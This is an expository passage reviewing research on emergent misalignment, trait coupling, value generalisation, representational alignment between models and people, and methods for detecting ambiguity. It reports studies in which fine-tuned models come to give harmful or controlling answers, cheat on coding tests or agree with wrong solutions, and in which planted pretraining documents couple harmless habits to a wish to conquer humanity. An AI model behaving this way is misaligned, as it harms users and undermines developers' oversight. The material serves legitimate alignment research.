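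When Terry asked the copies to explain their unusual ratings, some answers defended the number, some contradicted it, and some made no sense. One copy, asked about its rating of 1 for gay marriage, answered that it should have been a 9. Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions, which the original model tends to deny having, or that fine-tuning made them less coherent and their ratings noisier. Training another copy on favourite colours would help test both explanations. Without such a comparison, the study shows that political answers changed, but it gives little reason to think the politics people associate with the teams caused the change.

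Researchers are not very good at predicting the side effects of narrow training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets, some with more obvious side effects than others. The researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. The datasets came from a search for effects that readers wouldn't expect, so people would probably do better on ordinary data. Still, the language model's score shows that the examples contained clues that the researchers missed.

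### Was the persona already there?

To predict text well, a language model has to represent who might be writing it, because a doctor, a teenager and a con man would each continue the same sentence differently. According to the *persona* explanation, secretly flawed code is evidence that its author is malicious or reckless, so training on it changes the model's representation of the author. The model uses that same representation for every subject, so its answers about cooking and politics change too. Presenting the code as course material gives an innocent reason for the flaws, which would account for the control result.

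Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) support a version of this view in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned copies of two models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They trained some copies on answers from a model instructed to be evil, and others on ordinary incorrect advice. The copies trained on the "evil" answers became much more misaligned on other questions, but their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Training on incorrect advice lowered the test scores but caused almost no misalignment.

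An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. Merely wrong answers didn't count. This somewhat biased the comparison, because training on openly malicious answers naturally does more to produce harmful intent. Other studies, including Nadaf's, do find broad misalignment after training on bad advice.

Nadaf tested the persona explanation by intervening inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before it had received any bad training. The model was given the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious, so any difference in internal activity had to come from the description. Nadaf did this in four subject areas, including code, and extracted a small set of directions from each. On a scale where identical sets score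 1, the four sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random sets would score about 0.0008.

Nadaf calls the parts common to all four areas a persona subspace. Nadaf subtracted it from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, and also added it to the model without fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% |
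| The same, with a random subspace of equal size removed | 27.5% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of equal strength caused no misalignment. Nadaf stopped the series at 45.4% because stronger doses made many answers incoherent.

Removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow lesson. Its score for giving bad advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that never learns to give bad advice about money is unlikely to spread bad advice to other subjects, so the 0.0% is weak evidence about why narrow training spreads. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's capacity to represent a character at all. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.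 Adding it seems to provide stronger evidence for the persona explanation, since those directions alone were enough to produce misaligned answers on many subjects.

Another result fits the persona explanation poorly. When Nadaf fine-tuned this model on the two versions of the flawed code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after the ordinary version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the course version. If anything, this is the reverse of what Betley's team found. A finer measurement showed that, as expected, the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly when the code had no innocent explanation. But a step on ordinary chat pushed it even more strongly. All these results come from one fairly small model.

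Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad advice and bad code over four subjects. If the examples are evidence about the author, bad answers in four subjects should be stronger evidence than bad answers in one. On Nadaf's main measure, the probability of misaligned answers rose more than expected from the separate effects of the four subjects. But the rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four subjects and averaged 15.4% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

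### Distance from the default

If a model has a default persona, training that changes this persona should spread further than training that doesn't. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea, suggesting that the helpful assistant a model presents without special instructions also influences its behaviour under every other system prompt. The paper mentions a case reported by OpenAI, in which training rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" system prompt. The habit spread to other prompts, and the chatbot began mentioning goblins where they didn't belong.

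Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, combining two original models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning more briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and cheating on coding tests. They defined the *narrowness* of what a model learned as

$$\Delta(s) = B(s) - \overline{B}(\text{other prompts}),$$

where $B(s)$ measures how strongly the behaviour appears under the training prompt $s$, and $\overline{B}$ is its average under the others. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in 30% under other prompts, its narrowness is 60 percentage points.

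Before the fine-tuning, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the spread tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one of the original models and 0.59 for the other.

They then tested whether moving a prompt closer to the default would make training spread further. They trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would without one, which cut the prompt's distance from the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Later training under the playful prompt did spread further. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for agreeing with wrong solutions, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for mentioning goblins.

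This is good evidence that the distance between contexts matters, but it's less clear that the distance measures a persona. Zhao and colleagues average the model's internal activity after a system prompt followed by web text, so any difference between the prompts, such as their length or topic, could contribute to the distance. Their results may show that training spreads between contexts the model represents as similar, whether or not a persona connects them.

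### Easy rules and nearby questions

Narrow training may spread because a broad rule is easier to learn than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was a more efficient and stable solution than misalignment confined to one subject. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", and networks often favour simple rules.

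Zhang and colleagues tried to get a model to learn the confined version by varying the size of its training steps and when that size changed. None of these schedules produced clearly better answers on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. They tried only a few kinds of schedule on one model and dataset, so other methods may still produce the confined version. Ease of learning is also compatible with the persona explanation. Nadaf suggests that a model that already represents reckless people may easily become reckless in general.

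Li and colleagues make a serious case that misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training prompts, and that this can be explained without an evil persona. They took 822 real user questions that could have an evil answer and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closer questions got more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. They calculated this from averages of small groups of questions, at whichever layer of the network gave the best result, so individual answers are less predictable than the figure suggests.

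They also changed the format of the training data but kept its content. In one dataset of unpopular tastes, for example, a response is a sentence about liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In the new version, the response is a short program that returns the same sentence. Such changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the content alone determined what kind of author the model imitated, the format shouldn't have made so much difference.

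A further test gave evidence against the idea of a single evil persona. Li and colleagues found the main direction in which misaligned and normal answers differed inside a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing this direction cut the model's misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. They also found the corresponding direction in a copy of the same original model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from the medical model raised its misaligned answers to 15.28%.

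Nadaf found nearly the same direction of change in three separately fine-tuned models, which seems to contradict this. But those three were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Li and colleagues also found a close match between models trained on medical and financial advice, but the directions differed when one of the models was trained on code. Nadaf's result may therefore reflect a disposition specific to giving advice. That explanation is incomplete, though, because Nadaf's persona subspace, taken from the model before fine-tuning, covered code about as well as the other subjects.

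Distance from the training prompts can't explain everything either, because it depends only on the questions and would be the same if all the training answers had been excellent. It helps to predict where a trained behavior will spread, but the behavior itself depends on the training answers. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a few random characters or word fragments to a question, which Li and colleagues found sometimes changed the model's answers a great deal.

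Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree. Some of the effect may therefore occur because further training weakens the model's earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to make such results comparable. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets under one procedure and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Most datasets had a control with the same prompts but good answers, and training on these controls caused almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse, so a single rate can hide differences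 that an explanation has to account for.

Researchers disagree about why narrow training spreads so broadly. Some attribute it to a persona, others to the intent implied by the data, and others to the training process. Each group has supported its explanation with different data, models and methods, so we can't yet tell from the results which explanation is right. More than one may be partly true. For example, a model could infer something about whoever wrote its training data and then apply it most strongly to questions like those it trained on.

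### Ducky and the whisky

In all these cases, researchers had to guess which connections the model had learned from its earlier training data. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created the connections themselves. They invented several characters, gave each one two unrelated traits, and wrote 1,000 documents about each character. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.

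They trained models on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and at first neither habit appeared much. Then they fine-tuned the models on only one of the habits, such as explaining science like a rubber duck. The other habit then appeared as well, in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character. Models that had not been trained on the documents learned only the habit in the fine-tuning data.

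The effect was fairly selective. When the researchers took a model that had read about Quanquer and fine-tuned it to show an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, it expressed a wish to conquer humanity in about 10% of answers. When they fine-tuned it to show an interest in AI, it never did. Across the three characters, these substitute habits brought out the hidden habit 0% to 10% of the time, while the habit described in the documents brought it out 49% to 93% of the time in the same model.

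Such couplings can also form chains. The researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. They then fine-tuned the model only on explaining science like a rubber duck. The model recommended whisky 64% of the time, even though no document had mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky.

Quantum mechanics doesn't resemble conquering humanity in any way a person would name, but the model connected the two because its earlier training text described someone who combined them. A person checking the later fine-tuning data would see only harmless answers about physics, and a person testing the model before fine-tuning would see nothing wrong. The experiment shows that earlier training text can determine what else a model learns from narrow training, though it doesn't prove that emergent misalignment works the same way. The earlier text also included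 a thousand documents about one character, and ordinary text may create weaker or contradictory connections.

### Sixty-six values

Developers usually train models on good values, but this can have side effects too. For instance, training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such effects systematically by training models on one value at a time and checking how this affected many other values.

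One study selected 66 values that were concrete enough to test from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. It used four starting models, from the Olmo and Qwen families, and two training methods. The first method trained the model to prefer whichever of two answers fitted the value better, using 4,000 pairs of answers per value. Existing data supplied enough pairs for only 49 of the values. The second method trained the model directly on written examples of good answers, and was possible for all 66.

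To see which values a model followed, the researchers wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions and the model has to choose one. A model's score $a$ for a value is its average alignment with that value, from 0 to 1, over all the scenarios that involve it. Let $a$ be the score for value $v_2$ before training on another value $v_1$, and $a'$ the score afterwards. The effect of the training on $v_2$ is then

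$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

The formula divides a gain by the largest possible gain and a loss by the largest possible loss. Suppose a model scores 0.60 for honesty. If training on compassion raises this to 0.70, then $G = 0.10/0.40 = 0.25$, a quarter of the possible gain. If it lowers the score to 0.45, then $G = -0.15/0.60 = -0.25$. A value of −1 would mean that the model never sides with honesty.

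For each model and training method, this gave a table with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested ones. Liu and colleagues then compared several measures of how similar the values are, to see whether any of them could have predicted the table.

The simplest method compares the wording of the values' descriptions. A standard program turns each description into a list of numbers, and similar descriptions get similar lists. The best methods instead use the model's internal activity. In one, the model processes answers that support a value and answers that go against it, and the average difference in internal activity between the two sets represents the value. The researchers could do this before training the model on any of the values.

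| Measure of similarity between two values | Rank correlation with the effects of training |
|---|---|
| Wording of their descriptions | 0.05 |
| Internal activity when the model applies them | 0.45 |

The wording of the descriptions was therefore almost useless for predicting which values would rise or fall together. The program that compared them isn't the only reason, because it predicted the effects much better when Liu and colleagues used it on example answers, though still not as well as internal activity did. Example answers evidently contain information about a value that its description leaves out.

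So two principles can sound alike but affect a model's behaviour quite differently, and training on one principle can strengthen another that shares no words with it. Someone writing a list of principles can't identify these cases just by reading it. The result might be less extreme for a list with many near-synonyms, because Liu and colleagues removed duplicates from theirs.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained 64 models, each on a different set of six values, and then inserted an answer that contradicted those values into each model's conversations. Models tended to hold to their values better when the six values were similar in internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity of wording was 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance.

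Different models also seem to represent the values in similar ways. Liu and colleagues made a table of similarities between all 66 values for each of the eight combinations of model and training method. On average, these tables had a rank correlation of 0.84 with one another. The tables measure similarity inside the models, so their agreement doesn't show that training changes the models' behaviour in the same way, or that people would find the same values similar. All eight combinations used models from just two families, and other models might agree less.

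A rank correlation of 0.45 is useful for comparing options, but its square is about 0.20, so similarity in internal activity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank. No measure of this kind can explain all of the rest, because it gives one number for each pair of values, while training on honesty may affect compassion more than training on compassion affects honesty. Tversky found the same kind of asymmetry in people's similarity ratings of North Korea and China. But Liu and colleagues calculated that a perfect symmetric measure could still reach a correlation of 0.89, so asymmetry explains only a small part of the gap.

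Much of the remainder may depend on the training examples. Four thousand answers chosen for their honesty may also be unusually short, blunt or formal, and the model could learn any of these properties along with honesty. Every test also sets one value against another. If a model's score for compassion falls after training on honesty, the model may have become less compassionate in general, or it may only give compassion less weight when the two conflict. A developer would need to know which, but $G$ is the same in both cases.

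## Do people and machines find the same things similar?

Someone who asks a house-sitter to take care of anything precious doesn't have to define "precious", because the house-sitter already has nearly the same concept. A short specification could work just as well for an AI system that had people's concepts. The hopeful view is that capable learners will acquire those concepts without being designed to, because any good predictor has to learn the structure of the world.

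### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth defends a version of this view, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he says that if the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts have a faithful and robust translation into the concepts a strong AI uses internally, and the translation isn't very long. Length matters because instilling a long translation would take great precision.

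Wentworth also argues that if the hypothesis fails badly, an AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because nothing inside it would correspond to what the words mean. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would go by its own idea of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that idea but needed fewer resources. Researchers looking inside it would find only loose correlations with anything people understand. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in that case, though he also assumes that people will build superhuman agents that pursue goals. He puts the probability of such a failure at about 10–20%.

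Yudkowsky, whose views the essay tries to reconstruct, replied in the comments that the answer depends on the concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find an AI thinking about electrons. He expects much larger differences in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. "Easy to understand" is one, and an AI that never experiences effort may have nothing like it. He counts human values among the heavily reflective concepts. Another commenter answered that predicting people requires modelling what they want, so a good predictor should represent their values fairly explicitly. That seems plausible, though less so for wants that rarely show in behaviour.

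### How to compare two sets of concepts

When a network processes an item, it represents the item as a list of numbers, which are its internal activity. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *representational alignment* for how much two systems' internal representations agree. Researchers can compare which items each system treats as similar. They can't compare the lists directly, because one network may use 500 numbers and another 5,000, and nobody has such a list for a person.

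To compare a model with people, researchers ask people to rate how similar or different the items in each pair are, compute the distances between the same items in the model, and correlate the ratings with the distances. Suppose the robot's owner rates differences from 1 to 9. Model A represents the passport as (0, 0), the flyer as (3, 0) and the child's drawing as (3, 4). The distance is 3 between the passport and the flyer, 4 between the flyer and the drawing, and 5 between the passport and the drawing.

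| Pair | Owner's rating of the difference | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport and drawing | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Flyer and drawing | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Passport and flyer | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Model A ranks the pairs in the opposite order to the owner, so the rank correlation is −1. Model B swaps only the last two pairs, which gives 0.5. Real studies use far more items, because a random ordering of three pairs has a one in six chance of matching hers perfectly.

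In an *odd-one-out task*, people see three items and pick the one that least belongs with the other two. For a model, researchers find the closest pair and count the remaining item as its choice. The owner and model B would pick the flyer, but model A would pick the drawing. A random guess would match the owner's choice a third of the time.

### Are models converging?

The same approach works for comparing two networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to pictures and sentences.

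They argue that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, that larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and that simplicity bias pushes networks towards the same one. They also derive convergence for an idealised world. A learner there practises telling whether two observations occurred close together in time, and its similarity score for observations $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

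$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If cups and saucers occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is $\log 4$. If each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, pictures occur together as often as their matching sentences do, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues concede that real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. For example, it is hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

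Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented images more similarly. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

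Several papers in 2026 argued for a narrower claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise when networks get wider or deeper, even if the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and used the scores that still came out to set a threshold $\tau$. The corrected score is

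$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

so a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover small neighbourhoods or the whole space.

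Even the agreement between vision and language models about nearest neighbours depends on how many items there are to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, and the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, a small collection may contain only one other car. In a large collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

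When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed stable. They take this to mean that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Agreement on details is possible, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Among newer language models, those with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests did not match vision models more closely, contrary to the earlier trend.

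Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that these critics' tests differ in strength. The ten nearest items among 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the drop at least partly reflects the change of scale. They also attribute the weakened CKA trend partly to Gröger and colleagues' use of the best-matching layers of each pair of models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size had the same direction after correction as before. They consider global convergence an open question.

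The dispute is partly about the scale at which agreement should count as convergence. A specification often depends on agreement at the finer scale. For example, a robot that groups drawings with drawings may still have to tell a child's own drawing from a flyer with a child's drawing printed on it.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they resembled one another mainly in how they processed their input. The resemblance was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. The paper concludes that learning makes models differ, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. Unrelated representations can also get high CKA scores, so the comparison needs some caution,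 but it does show that a high score alone isn't evidence that models have learned the same things about the world.

### Do models agree with people?

Networks' similarity judgments could match one another but still differ from people's. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) compared people and vision models on odd-one-out tasks at three levels. The tasks tested broad differences between categories, fine distinctions within a category, and the boundaries between categories. The table shows how often the models picked the same image as most people did.

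| Level | People's agreement with one another | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Within a category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Category boundaries | 89.2% | up to 93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The weakest model was hardly better than chance on broad categories, even though such models are good at recognising objects. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle text and images, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better. Newer models may do better.

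To fine-tune the vision models, the researchers trained a "teacher" model to imitate human choices, used it to label many new image triplets, and then trained the vision models on those labels. The fine-tuned models placed the lizards closer to the other animals. They matched the majority choice on broad categories more often than people matched one another, which is possible because individuals often depart from the majority. In 32 of 40 tests, they also got better at learning a new category from a single labelled picture.

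This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach models human concepts, but it counts somewhat against the idea that models acquire them unaided. Before the fine-tuning, models trained with different objectives organised images quite differently, and they became much more alike after learning from human judgements. DINOv2, the best model on broad categories before fine-tuning, is also the vision model Koepke and colleagues used most, so other vision models might share less with language models than their results suggest.

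More capable models don't reliably match people more closely either. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* cites a study in which models that were better at recognising objects often agreed less with human similarity judgements. It also reports a comparison of 1,010 word meanings in 41 languages, in which meanings related to number and kinship matched best across languages, while those for natural kinds and common actions matched much less well. If people got their concepts mainly from the structure of the world, we might have expected natural kinds to be among the best matched.

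People's judgements also change with context, as they did when Tversky asked which country was most like Austria. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of pictures of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. An ordinary model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the cart and the canoe are vehicles. People who also see a picture of a deer pick the canoe, because the dog and cart pictures both contain animals.

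Born and colleagues let the context change the similarity score. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ represent two images and $c$ is the context image, the score is

$$s_{i,j\mid c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j,$$

where a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. The matrix gives some directions in the space more weight and others less, so a deer can make "contains an animal" count for more. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored context. It is a working example of the context-dependent scales that could answer Goodman, but here the researchers supply the context as a picture, which nobody would do for a robot tidying a room.

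These tests used photographs, and agreement about lizards and canoes may not extend to fairness or loyalty. Liu and colleagues found a match in how language models represent values, but the match was between models, not between models and people.

### Shared concepts before shared values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. We state values in terms of concepts, so agreeing on the words achieves little if each side means something different by them. One of their examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and the child may both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about which division is fair.

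Rane and colleagues also use Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit sits in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and everything the speaker does would fit all three. An AI system can likewise use English correctly in every conversation so far and still mean something different by it than people do. People reduce such misunderstandings by talking and working together, and Rane and colleagues want AI systems to adjust their concepts in the same way.

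The argument is convincing for values that someone states in words, but the order needn't be strict. The adult and the child can agree that one will pour and the other will choose a glass, without first agreeing about volume. A child may also learn the concept of volume partly through arguments about what is fair.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection to Huh and colleagues, arguing that a match between two models may be a spurious correlation unless something determines what an internal state stands for. The paper recommends studying what representations do within the whole system.

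### Having a concept and acting on it

Even if the robot's concepts matched its owner's perfectly, her original six verdicts would still leave it to choose among "carries a name", "lay in a drawer" and "would be missed", which are all ordinary human concepts. Sharing her concepts would make the robot less likely to consider rules like "grue", but it wouldn't rule out any of these three.

Yudkowsky raised this as a separate worry in his reply to Wentworth. He doubts that machine learning can reliably direct an AI towards what its builders want, even if the AI has an internal concept that corresponds to it, and he guessed that more of their disagreement lay there. Wentworth answered that they probably agreed, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One possible alternative he mentions is "retargeting the search", which means finding the process inside a network that searches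 for plans and changing what it searches for. So even Wentworth, a leading defender of natural abstraction, doesn't infer that a system with the right concepts will pursue the right goal.

Networks might even converge on a mistake. Huh and colleagues expect a bias toward simplicity to make networks more alike, but the same bias can also lead them to the same shortcut, as in the experiment with digits and vehicles.

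Shared concepts help more when the owner can give instructions in words. If she tells the robot to keep whatever she would miss, and it understands her, that one sentence rules out sorting by name or drawer. With examples alone, she would have to think of cases like the junk letter. The robot must still be trained to act on what it understands.

A system that agrees with people on ordinary cases may also go wrong when it searches for extreme ones. Suppose the robot's idea of what she would miss agrees with hers for 999 objects in 1,000. If it sorts 5,000 of her belongings, it should make about five mistakes. If she then asks it to choose the present she would treasure most from a catalogue of a million items, it will misjudge about 1,000 of them at the same error rate. If it badly overrates even one, it may choose that item. The spinning robot arm exploited an error of this kind in its learned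 reward.

In some unusual cases, people disagree about whether a concept applies. One commenter on Wentworth's essay offered "marriage" as a concept that doesn't depend on the thinker. Another pointed out that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while other people would say they had. Even if a system learned perfectly how both sides use the word, that wouldn't determine which answer it should give.

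## Can a system detect the ambiguity and have it resolved?

The robot could have saved the child's drawing by noticing that its three candidate rules disagreed about it and asking its owner whether to keep it. The owner would have said yes, which would have ruled out every rule except "would be missed". To resolve this kind of ambiguity in general, a system has to find a case on which its candidate rules disagree and then get a verdict on that case.

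### Noticing an open case

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made detecting ambiguity one of the eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calling it *inductive ambiguity identification*. They wanted systems that notice when the training data leave a new case largely undetermined, and that ask a person only then. In their version of the tank story, a network learns to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but every Soviet tank in its pictures stands in sunshine and every American one under cloud. The network should notice that it has never seen a Soviet tank under cloud, and ask about one. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case from his own laboratory. His group had prepared the microscope slides for each type of bug on a different day, so a classifier identified the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in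 the slides.

A classifier can represent uncertainty by keeping a probability for each possible setting of its variables. If one variable records how much light matters, the classifier will be uncertain about a Soviet tank under cloud. Taylor and colleagues warn that having the right variables is hard in practice. Ordinary neural networks don't track this uncertainty by default, and they are often overconfident.

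*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method with an exact rule for when to ask. In "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, the system keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far. It answers a new case if the hypotheses agree to within a small margin $\varepsilon$. If they don't, it reports that the case is ambiguous and receives a label. The system fails if any answer is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and it should report ambiguity as rarely as possible.

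Asking the owner works well with the robot's three rules. Each time the rules disagree, the owner's answer eliminates at least one, so the robot never needs more than two answers. But if it considered all 256 possible rules, it would have to ask about every kind of object, because the rules that still fit would always split evenly on each remaining kind.

KWIK learning also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. If the robot's only rules were "carries a name" and "lay in a drawer", they would agree about the drawing, and the robot would bin it without asking. The talk discusses a weaker assumption, in which the system's starting probability for each rule is at least $1/k$ of what it should be. With $k = 10$, a rule that should start at 20% must start at 2% or more. Early results under this assumption were promising in some settings, but the system must still give a nonzero starting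 probability to every rule that should have one.

### Training two rules to disagree

A neural network doesn't come with a list of hypotheses, so someone has to make it produce one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a method called DivDis. In the paper's running example, every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. DivDis also requires unlabelled pictures from the situations in which people will use the system. Some of these pictures show cows on sand.

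The network has a shared body and several *heads*, each of which gives its own answer. With two heads, the method goes as follows.

1. Show the network some labelled pictures and some unlabelled ones.
2. Measure each head's errors on the labelled pictures.
3. Measure how much one head's answers on the unlabelled pictures reveal about the other's. This is their *mutual information*.
4. Check that each head gives a reasonable mix of answers, so that neither can just say "cow" every time.
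5. Adjust the weights to reduce all three quantities, and repeat.
6. Find the few unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label them.
7. Keep the head that gets most of these right.

In step 5, the training minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{mix}}(f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is head $i$ and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of steps 3 and 4.

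Simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features, because a head that always contradicts the other on the unlabelled pictures is using the same feature backwards. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads use the background, the mutual information between their answers is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because each answer determines the other. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, they disagree on half the pictures and the mutual information is zero.

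Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. They report accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds over land. DivDis reached 82.4% with 16 extra labels, while an ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8%. With four extra labels, it outperformed two other methods that used 128. On the joined images of digits and vehicles from the earlier work on simplicity bias, it exceeded 75% where existing methods did no better than guessing, and one label was enough to identify the better head.

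DivDis doesn't always outperform older methods. On a standard set of face photographs, it scored 55.0% on its worst-performing group, while an older method scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using group labels. Without those labels for tuning, the older method fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

The method depends heavily on the unlabelled pictures. If they also showed cows only on grass, nothing would make the heads' predictions differ, and no picture would be worth asking about. The robot's equivalent would be to look around the house before tidying it. It would see the junk letter and the drawing, but it might not come across the late father's voicemails for years.

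### One answer about a coin

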